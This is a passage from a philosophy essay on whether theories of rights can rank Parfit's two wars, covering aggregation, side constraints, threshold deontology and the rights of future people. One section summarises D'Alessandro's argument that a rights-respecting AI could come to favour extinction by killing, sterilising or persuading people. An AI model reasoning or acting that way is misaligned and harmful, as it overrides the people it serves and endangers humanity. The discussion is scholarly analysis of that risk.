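We can apply the same method to Parfit's wars by pairing each of the 80 million people who die in the second step with one who dies in the first, and treating the two deaths as equally bad. That leaves 7.84 billion deaths in the first step unpaired, so the first step is greater. But pairing doesn't show that it is 99 times as great. To show that, we would have to add up the deaths.

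Someone who agrees with Taurek can still resist this argument. A's death and B's death are not equally bad for A or for B, so the argument needs a point of view that belongs to neither of them. According to Pomona College, Kamm was concerned throughout with the objection that things are only ever better or worse from someone's point of view.

Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate ethics*, defended saving the larger number on grounds of equality: "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Taurek could answer that tossing a coin also treats people equally, because it gives each the same chance. But Parfit's reply should appeal to a rights theorist, because if killing another 80 million people makes a war no graver, their rights make no difference to its gravity. His reply also supports the 99 to 1 ratio, at least as a count of victims. He ranks the steps differently because he includes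 the people who would have lived later.

#### Adding some claims but not others

A different worry about aggregation is that if any claims can be added, enough trivial ones could outweigh a serious one. *Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram, 2006) quotes T. M. Scanlon's example of Jones, a man trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. His hand is mashed and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would mean turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that still has an hour to run.

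Under Scanlon's theory, only individuals can object to a moral principle. No viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering, so we should rescue him now, however many people are watching. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, joked that a few Harvard philosophers might rescue Jones, but said that the example fails as an appeal to commonly held moral convictions.

Many philosophers want to justify rescuing Jones without having to toss a coin between saving one life and saving five. Theories of *limited aggregation* try to make this possible by allowing claims to be added together only if they are strong enough to be relevant to the claims on the other side. Missing fifteen minutes of football is too minor to be relevant to agony, but one person's death is clearly relevant to another's. Since all the claims in the basic count are claims not to be killed, limited aggregation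 leaves the ratio at 99 to 1.

The choice between these methods could matter in the version where survivors are also wronged. If those wrongs are very minor compared with death, they are not counted and the ratio returns to 99. If they are serious enough to count, the ratio is higher. The choice therefore affects how much greater the first step is, or whether we can compare the steps at all, but none of the methods makes the second step greater.

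### Extinction without killing

In Feinberg's childless world, everyone freely agrees to have no more children, so no living person's rights are violated. On the counting view, humanity's extinction in that world is therefore no worse than peace.

The count is also zero in Parfit's later example, in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years and have no children, and gains from doing so. Parfit thought it would probably still be very much worse if human history ended this way, given what later people could have achieved in the next million or billion years, on Earth and elsewhere in the galaxy. But he admitted that the principles he was rejecting were not obviously mistaken, because we may doubt that anything can be bad if it is bad for no one. A defender of the counting view can share that doubt and accept that nothing bad has happened.

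Zero is the right score only if everyone agrees. Children too young to take part in the decision might grow up to be the last generation, with nobody to look after them in old age, and might have a complaint against the adults who decided.

If an attacker sterilised people by force, each victim would suffer a rights violation. On the counting view, the difference between sterilising no one and sterilising 80 percent of the population is therefore four times the difference between sterilising 80 and 100 percent. The ratio would be the same if the attacker killed them, because it doesn't depend on how much weight each violation has. Counting victims thus gives no reason to rank the differences differently in the two cases, yet more British participants judged the second difference greater when Schubert and colleagues asked about sterility instead of death, without mentioning an attacker.

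Their preliminary study of Americans also suggests that people consider more than the victims when they judge extinction. The better participants expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction would be, with a correlation of 0.51, even though the quality of that future doesn't affect how many people a catastrophe kills. However, participants with an optimistic temperament also judged extinction to be worse, which may explain part of the correlation.

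Coleman and colleagues found that people thought extinction would be worse if it were painful, which fits a concern for victims. On average, they still thought a painless extinction would be bad. But a painless extinction could involve killing everyone in their sleep, so we can't infer what they would think of Feinberg's childless world. Most participants had assumed that extinction would come through a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused a great deal of suffering.

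### Killing the last survivors

Suppose a natural disaster has killed 99 percent of humanity, and an aggressor then kills the remaining 80 million people. Only the aggressor has violated rights, those of his 80 million victims. On the counting view, his attack is one ninety-ninth as grave as the war that kills 99 percent, even though the attack ends humanity and the war leaves people who could rebuild.

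The aggressor adds exactly the second step in Parfit's comparison to the disaster, the step from 99 percent dead to total extinction. If V is 100L and the survivors had a 90 percent chance of recovering, killing them causes about eight times as much expected loss as the war that kills 99 percent.

We can also compare this aggressor with one who destroys a country of 80 million in a world that has had no disaster, where the other 7.92 billion people live on. Both aggressors violate 80 million rights, so on the counting view their acts are equally grave. Anyone who thinks it is worse to kill the last 80 million people must be giving weight to something other than the number of killings.

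The gap widens if the disaster leaves fewer people. Suppose it leaves 800,000, which is probably still enough to avoid dying out by Rodriguez's estimate. An aggressor who killed all of them would end humanity, but by this count would commit a wrong only 1/9,900 as grave as the war that kills 99 percent.

This result is harder for a rights theorist to accept than the zero for voluntary extinction, because someone has murdered every person on Earth. In Feinberg's world, the theorist can say that nobody has done anything wrong.

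One response is to count the share of living people killed rather than the number. The aggressor kills 100 percent of those alive and the war kills 99 percent, so the aggressor's act is slightly more serious. But by the same measure, killing the last two people on Earth would be more serious than killing 7.92 billion out of 8 billion. Counting shares also wouldn't change the ranking of Parfit's original steps, because the step from peace to 99 percent death would still count as 99 percent and the step from there to extinction as 1 percent.

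Another response is that the last survivors have further claims, such as a claim to carry on their families and communities or to preserve the memory of the dead. Killing the survivors would violate these claims too, which would make it graver than killing the same number of people in a crowded world. But for the aggressor's act to be as grave as the war, the wrong to each survivor would have to weigh as much as 99 ordinary killings. Someone killed in a crowded world also loses a family, a community and a chance to pass things on, so it is hard to see how the survivors' further claims could add the weight of 98 more killings.

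## Must a theory of rights rank outcomes at all?

A defender of rights can refuse to do the counting view's sums, replying that rights limit what people may do to one another and that it is a mistake to use them to measure how bad things are once somebody has ignored them. This reply fits the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), which describes deontology, the family of moral theories to which strict theories of rights usually belong, as concerned with which choices morality requires, forbids or permits. Parfit's claims were about outcomes, so they may fall outside what such a theory covers.

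### Constraints and goals

The American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known statement of this view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which defends a minimal state that only protects people's rights. He asked how someone who cares so much about rights could support an even smaller state, one that monopolises force but protects only the people who pay for protection. He answered that the question assumes that anyone who cares about rights must aim to minimise violations of them.

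He called a theory with that aim a "utilitarianism of rights", because it keeps the structure of utilitarianism but minimises rights violations instead of maximising happiness. In his example, a mob enraged by a crime is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could calm the mob by punishing a person he knows to be innocent. If the punishment is death and the mob would otherwise kill five people, one violation prevents five, so a utilitarian of rights has to execute the innocent person.

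Nozick instead treated rights as *side constraints*, which limit what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing rights violations. On this view, nobody may execute an innocent person, even to stop a mob from killing five others.

If rights violations matter so much, it can look irrational to forbid one that would prevent more of them. Nozick replied that people lead separate lives. Someone who goes to the dentist to avoid worse pain later bears the pain and also gets the benefit. But when one person is sacrificed for others, no larger being called society bears the loss and enjoys the gain. He concluded that "there is no moral outweighing of one of our lives by others". This is close to Taurek's objection to adding up losses, though Taurek was asking whom to rescue and Nozick was asking whom we may harm.

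Side constraints forbid both of Parfit's wars, regardless of the number of victims or the effect on humanity's future. Someone who holds only this view doesn't rank the outcomes, so they can't compare the difference between peace and 99 percent death with the difference between 99 percent death and extinction.

Nozick thought that a careful definition of side constraints should exclude "gimmicky" ways of turning them into rankings, such as giving violations an enormous negative weight. In one version he considered, each person gives infinite negative weight to their *own* violations and only finite weight to other people's. A leader deciding whether to launch would then count both wars as infinitely bad, and the difference between them would be undefined. A bystander, who violates nothing, would still add up finite weights.

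### Rights as part of how good an outcome is

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen thought that a theory need not choose between ignoring outcomes and ignoring rights. In "Rights and Agency" (1982), he proposed a "goal rights system", in which respect for rights is one of the things that make an outcome better, violations make it worse, and people consider both when deciding what to do.

In one of Sen's examples, Donna learns that a gang is planning to beat up her friend Ali. She can find out where to warn him only by breaking into Charles's room. A strict side constraint forbids the break-in, because it would violate Charles's rights and Donna is not the one attacking Ali. Sen thought this was wrong. If the violation of Ali's rights is part of what would make the outcome bad, Donna has a reason to prevent it, and that reason can be strong enough to justify a lesser violation. Sen returned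 to the idea in a 1985 lecture, *Rights as Goals*.

Parfit's comparison applies directly to Sen's view, because that view evaluates outcomes. But Sen made rights only one element in the value of an outcome, so his ranking of the two steps depends on what else counts. If nothing counts except rights violations among the living, his view becomes the counting view, and the first step is 99 times as great as the second. If the lives or achievements of later generations also count, the second step can be much greater.

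### Choices that constraints leave open

Nozick pointed out that a theory can combine constraints with a goal, by requiring people to pursue the goal as well as they can without violating any constraint. He did not claim that the correct theory includes such a goal. But even a theory with only constraints permits whatever it doesn't forbid, which can include choices based on the size of Parfit's two steps.

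Suppose a general has armed a weapon that is equally likely to kill 99 percent of people or everyone. An engineer who had no part in this has time to alter one of two circuits:

- If she alters the first circuit, the weapon will fail if it was going to kill 99 percent, but it will still kill everyone if it was going to kill everyone.
- If she alters the second circuit, the weapon will kill 99 percent in either case.

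Altering the first circuit gives her an even chance of peace or extinction. Altering the second ensures that some people survive, but 7.92 billion will certainly die. If outcomes are what matter, she should alter the first circuit if the step from peace to 99 percent death is greater than the step from 99 percent death to extinction, and the second circuit if it is smaller.

She violates nobody's rights by altering either circuit, and she might not violate any by walking away. To show that the supporter of the smaller state is consistent, Nozick described a conception of rights on which failing to give people what they need, even what they need to protect their rights, does not violate their rights. He added that a consistent position may still be unacceptable.

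A rights theorist could advise the engineer without adding up different people's claims. If nobody knows who would survive the smaller catastrophe, each living person has a 0.5 percent chance of surviving if the engineer does nothing, a 50 percent chance if she alters the first circuit, and a 1 percent chance if she alters the second. The gains are 49.5 and 0.5 percentage points, so everyone alive has a much stronger claim that she alter the first. Even a theorist who agrees with Nozick that no life outweighs another therefore gets the same 99 to 1 ratio as on the counting view, as long as only the living have claims.

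Governments face less tidy versions of her choice. McMahan compared keeping nuclear weapons as a deterrent with giving them up, assuming that keeping them made nuclear war more likely and giving them up made Soviet domination more likely. He argued that a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely by a similar amount. He also noted that the worse nuclear war is compared with domination, the more added risk of domination we should accept to make war less likely. We therefore need to know how much worse one outcome is than the other, as well as which is worse.

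A rights theorist might avoid McMahan's comparison by objecting that deterrence threatens to kill innocent people. That objection would rule out one of the policies without ranking outcomes, but it would not help a government choose between two harmless ways of making catastrophes less likely.

Uncertainty also makes constraints harder to apply. Almost any policy has some chance of leading to killings, so we need to know how likely a violation must be before the constraint forbids the policy. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney discusses a common proposal that an act is permissible if the agent's confidence that it would violate a constraint is below some threshold. He objects that the threshold seems arbitrary. The proposal also ignores how many people would die. With a threshold of 1 percent, it would allow an act with a 0.9 percent chance of killing everyone and forbid one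 with a 1.1 percent chance of killing a single person.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, explains why rules that cover only some options give poor guidance. He is writing about AI systems, but the reasoning also applies to people. An agent might face four options, A, B, C and D, with rules that rate A as pretty good and B as pretty bad but don't evaluate C or D. The agent could set morality aside and choose on some other basis, which would not reliably lead to moral behaviour. Or it could choose A, although C or D might be much better.

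A strict follower of Nozick can consistently answer that "permitted" is a verdict and that it applies to both of the engineer's circuits. But this means the engineer may choose between them by tossing a coin, even though billions of lives and the survival of humanity depend on her choice. Few people would accept that morality gives her no reason to prefer one over the other.

Judging past wrongs raises the same problem. Suppose two generals are on trial, one for trying to kill 99 percent of humanity and the other for trying to kill everyone. Both violated constraints, but the judges can't determine from that how much graver the second crime was. If they count intended victims, it was about 1 percent graver. If they think it was much graver than that, they are relying on something besides the victims' right not to be killed.

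### How much must be at stake?

Nozick left open whether side constraints are absolute or whether people may violate them to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". He wrote in a footnote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. It is hard to avoid when discussing Parfit's wars, because killing 99 or 100 percent of people would be such a horror.

*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) criticises Nozick's chapter for moving from "to some extent" to "entirely". The criticism seems fair of his argument from separate lives. That argument gives a good reason not to kill one person to save five, but it needs more support to show that nobody may kill one person to save five billion.

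Deontologists disagree about this. McNaughton and Rawling (2011) explain in *Deontological ethics* that Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Others hold that constraints always matter but can be overridden, especially when that is the only way to avoid catastrophe. This position is often called *threshold deontology*. Cook defends it under the name "moderate deontology" and describes a threshold of bad consequences beyond which people may violate a constraint to prevent them. If the threshold for killing an innocent person were 1,000 lives, it would be wrong to kill one to save five people but permissible to save 2,000.

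The usual complaint is that choosing any such number, say 1,000 rather than 900, is arbitrary. Moore (2018), in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, reports the legal philosopher Larry Alexander's worry that thresholds are "hopelessly ad hoc" and that deontologists add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

Even if deontologists agreed on a number, they would still have to decide which losses count towards it. The table shows whether someone could permissibly kill an innocent person to prevent each of Parfit's steps. It assumes that the survivors of the smaller war would certainly recover and that, where the future counts, it is worth 800 billion lives, 100 times the number of people now alive.

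| Threshold | First step, counting only the living | Second step, counting only the living | First step, counting the future too | Second step, counting the future too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million lives | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 billion lives | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 billion lives | No | No | No | Yes |

In the bottom row, those who count only the living never permit the killing, because there are fewer than 10 billion living people to save. Those who also count future people permit it only to prevent the second step. Their disagreement about Parfit's ranking thus becomes a disagreement about when killing is permissible.

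Many people would put the threshold far below a billion lives, and both steps would then pass it whether or not future lives count. Counting future lives would matter more in smaller catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has left only 800,000 people on Earth, and someone can save them only by killing an innocent person. With a threshold of 1 million lives, the killing is permissible if future lives count, but wrong if only the living do, even though humanity will end without it.

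However, counting the future weakens rights in other cases. Suppose we compare the threshold with the *expected* loss, the size of the loss multiplied by how much the killing lowers its probability. If the future is worth 800 billion lives, killing an innocent person would pass the 1 million threshold whenever it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 1 in 800,000. If the future contains 80 quadrillion lives, as in the earlier calculation for a billion years on Earth, a reduction of 1 in 80 billion would be enough. The right would then protect hardly anyone, because people could justify killing by appealing to very slight effects on the risk of extinction.

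A threshold deontologist could avoid this by ignoring very small probabilities, or by raising the threshold when the loss is to people who do not yet exist. Either move would need a defence, and Alexander's complaint about arbitrariness would apply to both. Asking what most people think would not easily settle the matter, because the answers in the surveys by Schubert and colleagues shifted with the wording of the question.

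### What a morality of rights leaves out

In "Right-Based Moralities", a chapter of R. G. Frey's collection *Utility and Rights* (1984), the philosopher of law Joseph Raz argued against philosophers such as J. L. Mackie, who wanted to derive the whole of morality from rights. Raz said that a person has a right when, other things being equal, some aspect of that person's wellbeing is a sufficient reason to hold others to be under a duty. A morality founded only on rights therefore consists of rights, duties and whatever follows from them, and Raz thought this left out too much.

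Duties are not simply the strongest reasons, and a reason can be very strong without being a duty. For example, someone whose neighbour is locked out ought to let him use the phone, but has no duty to. If they have promised to saw off an overhanging branch in his garden this week, they have a duty to do so. Yet there is probably more reason to lend the phone than to saw off the branch this week instead of next. In Parfit's comparison, there could likewise be a powerful reason to prevent extinction even if nobody has a right to the existence of later generations.

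Raz also discussed collective goods, which benefit people in a society in amounts that no one else can control. Living in a tolerant society, for example, is in each resident's interest, but Raz thought that one person's interest is usually not enough to impose a duty on everyone else to keep it tolerant. He argued that people who value autonomy, the ability to shape one's own life, must still value some collective goods for their own sake. Nobody can choose to be an architect, for example, in a society without that profession. But he noted that some people may resist the idea that he has "a right that my society shall continue to exist".

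The survival of humanity after our deaths looks like a similar good, since it matters to many people now alive and nobody can divide it into shares. If Raz is right, losing it would be a loss to the living that individual rights will tend not to cover, even before we consider the people who would have lived later.

A rights theorist could reply that humanity as a group has a right to survive. Raz allowed for group rights, such as a people's right to self-determination, which rest on the combined interests of many members. Extinction would violate humanity's right and the smaller war would not, so the violation would add weight to the second step. But to make the second step greater than the first, it would have to weigh more than 7.84 billion killings. Raz also thought that the strength of a group right depends on the size of the group, so a right to survive would be weakest when a disaster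 had left only a few people to hold it.

Raz said that his considerations "do not amount to proof", and they rely on moral views that he did not defend in the chapter. His argument allows that an outcome can be bad without violating anyone's rights, but it does not show that the loss of the future is such an outcome, so it does not establish Parfit's ranking. Raz assumed that whatever is good is good because of its actual or possible contribution to human life. Someone could accept that and still deny that it is a loss when a happy life never begins.

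Defenders of rights can also accept Parfit's ranking. If he was right that the step from 99 percent death to extinction is worse than the step from peace to 99 percent death, then rights violations among the living cannot be all that makes a catastrophe bad. But the people killed in either war had a right not to be killed, and both wars are still wrong for that reason. Parfit's comparison doesn't show that it is permissible to execute an innocent person to calm a mob. Someone could refuse to do that, even to save five lives, and still think that the engineer should alter the second circuit.

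## What changes if the rights of future people are counted?

The counting view leaves out everyone born after a catastrophe begins, which is hard to defend. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit imagined leaving a man-trap on his land that maims a five-year-old ten years later. He thought he would be to blame even though the child did not exist when he left the trap. A rights theorist can explain this easily. The child has a right not to be maimed, and the person who left the trap violated it. The duty to avoid causing the injury applied from the start, ten years before it happened.

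A nuclear war leaves many similar dangers, such as contaminated ground and unexploded warheads. If the man-trap violates the child's rights, these dangers presumably violate the rights of people born long after the war, and a count of the war's wrongs should include those violations.

But "future people" can mean people who will exist, such as the descendants of the 80 million who survive Parfit's smaller war, or people who would have existed if humanity had not died out. The man-trap example shows only that the first group can have rights against us now, since people who never exist cannot be injured by a trap. Narveson (1967) warned against thinking of non-existent people as a special kind of people, as though they were waiting somewhere to be let in.

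### Rights that depend on being born

Feinberg called the rights of later generations "contingent rights". People who come into being will have interests in fertile soil and fresh air, and those interests need protection now because we can already damage them. He compared this to the law on unborn children. An unborn child can have a right to property, but only as a reservation for the right it will have after birth, and the reservation lapses if the child dies before then.

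We don't know who these later people will be, but Feinberg didn't think this weakened their claims. If we see shadowy human forms in the distance, we have a duty not to throw bombs at them, even if we can't tell who they are or how many.

A right that is contingent on a condition doesn't include a right to have that condition met. Reserving property for an unborn child gives it no right to be born, and a claim to fertile soil gives later generations no right to exist. Feinberg held this view tentatively and allowed that there might be a reason for such a right that he had not thought of.

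We can avoid violating a contingent right either by treating its holder properly or by making sure that it never has a holder. For most rights the second way makes little difference in practice, but it matters a great deal in Parfit's comparison, because extinction guarantees that nobody will exist to have a complaint.

### When extinction comes out as the lesser wrong

The war that kills everyone has no later victims. The war that kills 99 percent leaves descendants in a damaged world. Let F be the number of those descendants, and let k now stand for the average weight of the violations that the war causes each of them, with a killing still weighing 1. Leaving aside the wrongs to the survivors themselves, the totals are:

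War that kills 99 percent = 7.92 billion + Fk

War that kills everyone = 8 billion

Second step = 80 million − Fk

Once Fk is more than 80 million, the second step is negative, and extinction is the less serious of the two wars.

| Descendants (F) | Average weight (k) | Fk | War that kills 99 percent | Second step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.01 | 10 million | 7.93 billion | 70 million |
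| 8 billion | 0.01 | 80 million | 8 billion | 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.01 | 100 million | 8.02 billion | −20 million |
| 100 billion | 0.01 | 1 billion | 8.92 billion | −920 million |

These numbers are plausible. An average of 0.01 could mean that the after-effects of the war eventually kill one descendant in a hundred and leave the rest unharmed. If the surviving population grew by 1 percent a year, with one birth a year for every 50 people, it would produce 10 billion descendants in a little over 400 years. But the result depends on the damage lasting that long. In the first century there would be only about 275 million descendants, so k would have to be above 0.29. If each survivor also suffers wrongs that weigh half as much as a killing, the total that Fk must exceed falls from 80 million to 40 million.

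Extinction is the worst outcome both for Parfit and on the counting view when only present people are counted. If descendants are included, it may no longer be the worst on the counting view. Parfit thinks extinction is much worse than the smaller war because a long and populous future could follow the smaller war. When descendants' rights are counted, however, that future adds victims for as long as the war's damage lasts.

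So far the total includes only violations by the people who start the war. Someone ranking whole outcomes may think that a violation makes an outcome worse no matter who commits it, and then peace does badly too. Suppose 80 quadrillion people live over the next billion years, and one in every 5 million is murdered. Peace then involves 16 billion violations. The smaller war involves almost 24 billion if the survivors recover fully, and extinction involves 8 billion, which makes extinction the best of the three.

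The total number of rights violations can only go up as more people live. A rights theorist could try to offset this by giving an outcome credit for each right that people respect. But an outcome would then score higher simply because it contained more people whose rights were respected. This is very similar to the total view, except that it adds up respect for rights instead of wellbeing.

### Would an AI that respected rights favour extinction?

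These rankings may matter in practice even if no person would end humanity to reduce the number of rights violations. D'Alessandro argues that a powerful AI system could come to favour extinction by following principles that many deontologists accept.

His main example is the principle that our reasons not to harm are much stronger than our reasons to benefit. It explains why we may not kill one person to save one other. It also leads to an argument against having children:

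1. Having a child causes a person to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harmful acts are wrong unless their benefits are dramatically greater than their harms.
4. The benefits to a typical child are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. So it is wrong to have children.

The philosopher David Benatar reached a similar conclusion by arguing that most lives are very bad. This version needs only the weaker premise that the good in a typical life does not greatly outweigh the bad.

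D'Alessandro also describes a rights-based version, which holds that having a child imposes serious harms on someone who cannot consent in advance, while remaining childless violates nobody's rights, because people who never exist have none. Feinberg held the second claim but did not accept the first, and his account of contingent rights does not commit him to it.

The natural reply is that rights are side constraints. An AI that thought it wrong to have children would have to avoid helping anyone have them, but it would not be allowed to exterminate humanity to stop them. D'Alessandro accepts that this reply works in the simplest case, then looks for ways around it.

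An AI might expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or mass-produce digital minds, which would make it help create at least 10<sup>23</sup> beings. Some philosophers hold that we should violate fewer rights now if we would otherwise violate more ourselves later. An AI with that view could decide to kill about 10 billion people first. It could also refuse to help, or shut itself down, but D'Alessandro expects that its developers would then replace it, perhaps with a version so similar that the original AI would regard its successor's acts as its own.

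This is a problem only for theories that let people violate rights now to avoid committing more violations later. Under a strict constraint, the AI may not kill anyone now, whatever it expects to do later. The constraint would also rule out sterilising everyone by force, which D'Alessandro suggests some theories might permit. Most rights theorists would surely call forced sterilisation a grave violation in itself.

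Persuasion is harder to rule out. An AI that preferred a world without wrongdoing could try to convince people to stop having children, and it might need to convince only a small group of powerful leaders. If it convinced everyone through honest argument, the result would be Feinberg's childless world. D'Alessandro thinks such an extinction could still be a tragedy, as a suicide can be when the person was under severe social pressure. He also doubts that we can draw a clear line between rational persuasion and manipulation when the speaker is superhumanly persuasive.

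Constraints on killing don't help with failures to rescue, either. In a variant of the engineer's case, the general's weapon is certain to kill everyone unless she alters the second circuit, in which case 80 million people survive. If Fk is 100 million, saving them leads to more violations than it prevents, so she should let them die if all that matters is minimising violations. She would kill nobody by walking away, so a constraint against killing gives her no reason to stay. To reach the right answer, that she should save them, a rights theorist has to add a duty to rescue or deny that the descendants' injuries count in favour of extinction.

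D'Alessandro thinks that if people discovered that a version of their favourite theory committed them to ending humanity, most would take this as strong evidence against that version. He worries that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. He does not claim that deontologists actually have this commitment.

### Could the descendants complain about the war?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* explains that people alive now affect whether future people will exist, how many there will be and who they will be. The calculation of Fk accounts for their existence and number, but not their identity.

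Who we are depends on when our parents conceived us. If a couple conceives a month later, a different sperm and egg produce a different child. Parfit noted that the British miners' strike of 1974 made television close down an hour early, which changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He thought a choice between two national energy policies would also change when people conceive, and that the effects would spread until, after two centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy.

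If a war killed 7.92 billion people, hardly anyone later born to the survivors would have existed had there been peace, apart from children already conceived. Suppose radiation left by the war gives one of these people a fatal illness at 50, after a life well worth living. Her case is an example of the non-identity problem. She can't say that the war made her worse off, because without it she would never have lived.

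Parfit's contrast between two nuclear disasters shows how narrow the problem is. In one, a lazy technician fails to check a tank of buried waste, and two centuries later a leak kills and injures thousands. His laziness doesn't affect who is born, so it is worse for all those people. In the other, a community chooses a risky energy policy that leads to a similar disaster. These victims suffer just as much, but they owe their existence to the policy. The descendants in Parfit's wars are in the same position as this second group.

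The woman with the fatal illness might answer that the people who started the war violated her right not to be killed, even if they didn't make her worse off. McMahan (2021), in *Climate Change, War, and the Non-Identity Problem*, argues that even this complaint fails. In his central example, an infertile couple's only hope of a child is a pill for the woman, but the pill also harms the embryo with a slow poison, and the person who develops from it dies at 60. The child will have a right not to be killed, cannot waive it in advance, and will die because of what the mother did. Yet it seems permissible for her to take the pill. McMahan concludes that the right not to be killed implicitly excludes acts that a person needs in order to have a life worth living at all.

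McMahan then imagines another couple, who take a pill that makes sex more pleasurable. Like the fertility pill, it causes their child to die at 60. It also delays conception, so they have a different child from the one they would otherwise have had. Taking this pill is clearly wrong. But both pills affect the child in the same way, so if the pleasure pill violated the child's rights, the fertility pill would too. On McMahan's account, the difference is that the second couple could easily have had another child with a longer life.

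If he is right, starting the war is like taking the pleasure pill, because it causes worse-off people to exist when peace would have produced better-off ones. That is a serious objection to the war, but it doesn't violate the descendants' rights, so it adds nothing to Fk. If this is true of all the descendants, the second step returns to 80 million and the ratio to 99 to 1.

One could object that the fertility couple want a child, while people who start a nuclear war do not. Parfit's example of a drunk driver may seem to support this objection. The driver crashes and you lose a leg, which later saves you from being conscripted and killed in a war, yet he is still to blame. But Parfit explained this by what the driver could have known, and he thought that people who understand the facts about identity are in a different position. A general who has never thought about those facts may deserve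 blame for what he believes he is doing to later generations, without having violated their rights.

The descendants might instead have a right to some minimum level of wellbeing. McMahan replies that most people who lived more than five or six centuries ago had short lives of constant struggle, and it is hard to believe that their parents violated their rights by having them. Unlike the people who start the war, these parents didn't create the conditions their children were born into. But McMahan thinks a right this important would make it wrong to have a child who was bound to fall below the minimum, whoever was responsible for the conditions. So if there were such a right, these parents would still have acted wrongly.

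#### A wrong without a victim

Parfit denied that wrongs require victims, and he was inclined to think that non-identity makes no moral difference. He imagined two medical programmes, only one of which we can afford. The first treats a condition in pregnant women that would give their children a disability. The second finds women with another condition before they conceive and advises them to wait two months. Under either programme, 1,000 more children a year are born without the disability. The first programme prevents the disability in children who would otherwise have had it, while the second leads to different children being born. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile.

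McMahan finds this view attractive when he thinks about climate change but less so in other cases. Suppose someone is about to murder 20 people aged 50 who would otherwise live to 80, and we can stop him only by an act that also kills an innocent bystander. Most people would accept the bystander's death. Now suppose he is instead about to cause 20 people to exist who will die at 50, in place of 20 different people who would have lived to 80. McMahan doubts that preventing this would justify killing the bystander.

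Even if Parfit is right, the descendants' injuries don't bring back the reversal. The objection is that worse-off people will exist *instead of* better-off people. This makes the step from peace to 99 percent death larger, but it doesn't make the step from 99 percent death to extinction smaller, because extinction contains no better-off people. The drawback is that the two steps no longer add up to the direct difference between peace and extinction, so the objection doesn't fit a system that gives each outcome a single score.

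Counting the rights of future people also affects whether the survivors should have children. Darrel Moellendorf, in a passage McMahan discusses, points out that if we can violate a person's right only by bringing that person into existence, we can avoid doing wrong by not bringing them into existence. The survivors of a war that killed 99 percent of people would then have a strong reason to have no children, and humanity would die out if they all acted on it. McMahan replies that they have no such reason if the children's lives would be worth living and no better-off children are possible.

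His reply also undermines the argument against having children. Every parent causes someone to exist who will suffer and die. If those harms are inseparable from a life worth living, they fall outside the child's rights, just as the effects of the fertility pill do.

#### Complaints that survive

Some of the descendants could still complain. McMahan accepts that people have a right to a life worth living, and someone whose life is worse than nothing gains no compensating benefit from being born. If 1 percent of 10 billion descendants had such lives because of the war, and each wrong weighed as much as a killing, Fk would again be 100 million. Häyry (2024) argues in *The Unthinkable Conclusion* that Parfit's own premises, applied to lives not worth living, lead to a conditional form of antinatalism.

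Non-identity also doesn't affect the rights that later people have against one another. A descendant whose neighbour murders her has a complaint against the neighbour, however she came to exist. So if we count all rights violations, by anyone at any time, extinction can still rank above peace.

### Could possible people have a claim to exist?

All these results assume that people have no claims if extinction prevents them from existing. Beard and Kaczmarek challenge that assumption within Scanlon's theory, which says an act is wrong if every principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns had argued that we can't wrong people by never creating them, because wronging people requires ignoring their interests, and people who never exist bear no burdens.

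Beard and Kaczmarek reply that burdens are at most half of what matters to us, since we also have an interest in receiving benefits. They ask us to consider the outcome in which people who would otherwise never exist do exist, have good lives and are glad of it. If we follow a principle that prevents this outcome, we fail to do something that would have been good for those people, and they think this could be a reason to reject the principle. They don't claim that people who never exist are badly off.

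Beard and Kaczmarek draw on Parfit's late idea that existence can be good for people without being better for them than never existing. In a paper published after his death, Parfit proposed that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less. Extinction is then worse than a war that kills 99 percent of people, partly because it prevents later lives that people would have been glad to have. Parfit said in the same paper that he would return to the claim that every wrong requires someone with a complaint, but he never did, and Beard and Kaczmarek do not present their argument as his final view.

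Bad lives give some support to the view that possible people have claims. If we knowingly create someone whose life is worse than nothing, that person can object to existing, and it seems odd that existence should matter to people only when it is bad. Roberts examines a similar argument by McMahan and rejects the parallel. Under her loss distinction thesis, a loss counts only if the person exists to bear it, so the miserable child's loss counts but that of a happy child who is never born does not. She argues that parents must do well by the children they have, but were never obliged to have them. Beard and Kaczmarek offer a way to reject her distinction, but no argument that would force her to give it up. They admit that a contractualist can legitimately deny that possible people have claims.

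#### Is there a duty to have children?

If possible people have claims, a couple who decide against a third child might be wronging someone. Having the child could still wrong others, since each conception excludes countless other people who could have existed instead. Beard and Kaczmarek think a rival view, on which never existing is as bad as living a life of no value, has this problem. Almost any act would then give somebody a strong complaint, and almost every moral principle would be open to rejection.

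They answer that claims to exist are different in kind from the claims of existing people, which can take priority. They leave open how much priority. They also suggest that many people's views about procreation partly reflect a belief that prospective parents should be free to decide for themselves.

How weak these claims can be and still support Parfit depends on how many people extinction would prevent from existing. Call that number N, and suppose that failing to meet each person's claim counts w times as much as a killing. If the survivors of the war that kills 99 percent recover fully, about as many people get to exist after that war as after peace, so the first step, from peace to that war, stays at 7.92 billion. The second step, from that war to extinction, becomes 80 million + Nw, which is greater than the first if Nw is more than 7.84 billion.

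| People whom extinction prevents (N) | Weight each claim needs (w) |
|---|---|
| 800 billion | More than about 1 in 100 |
| 80 quadrillion | More than about 1 in 10 million |

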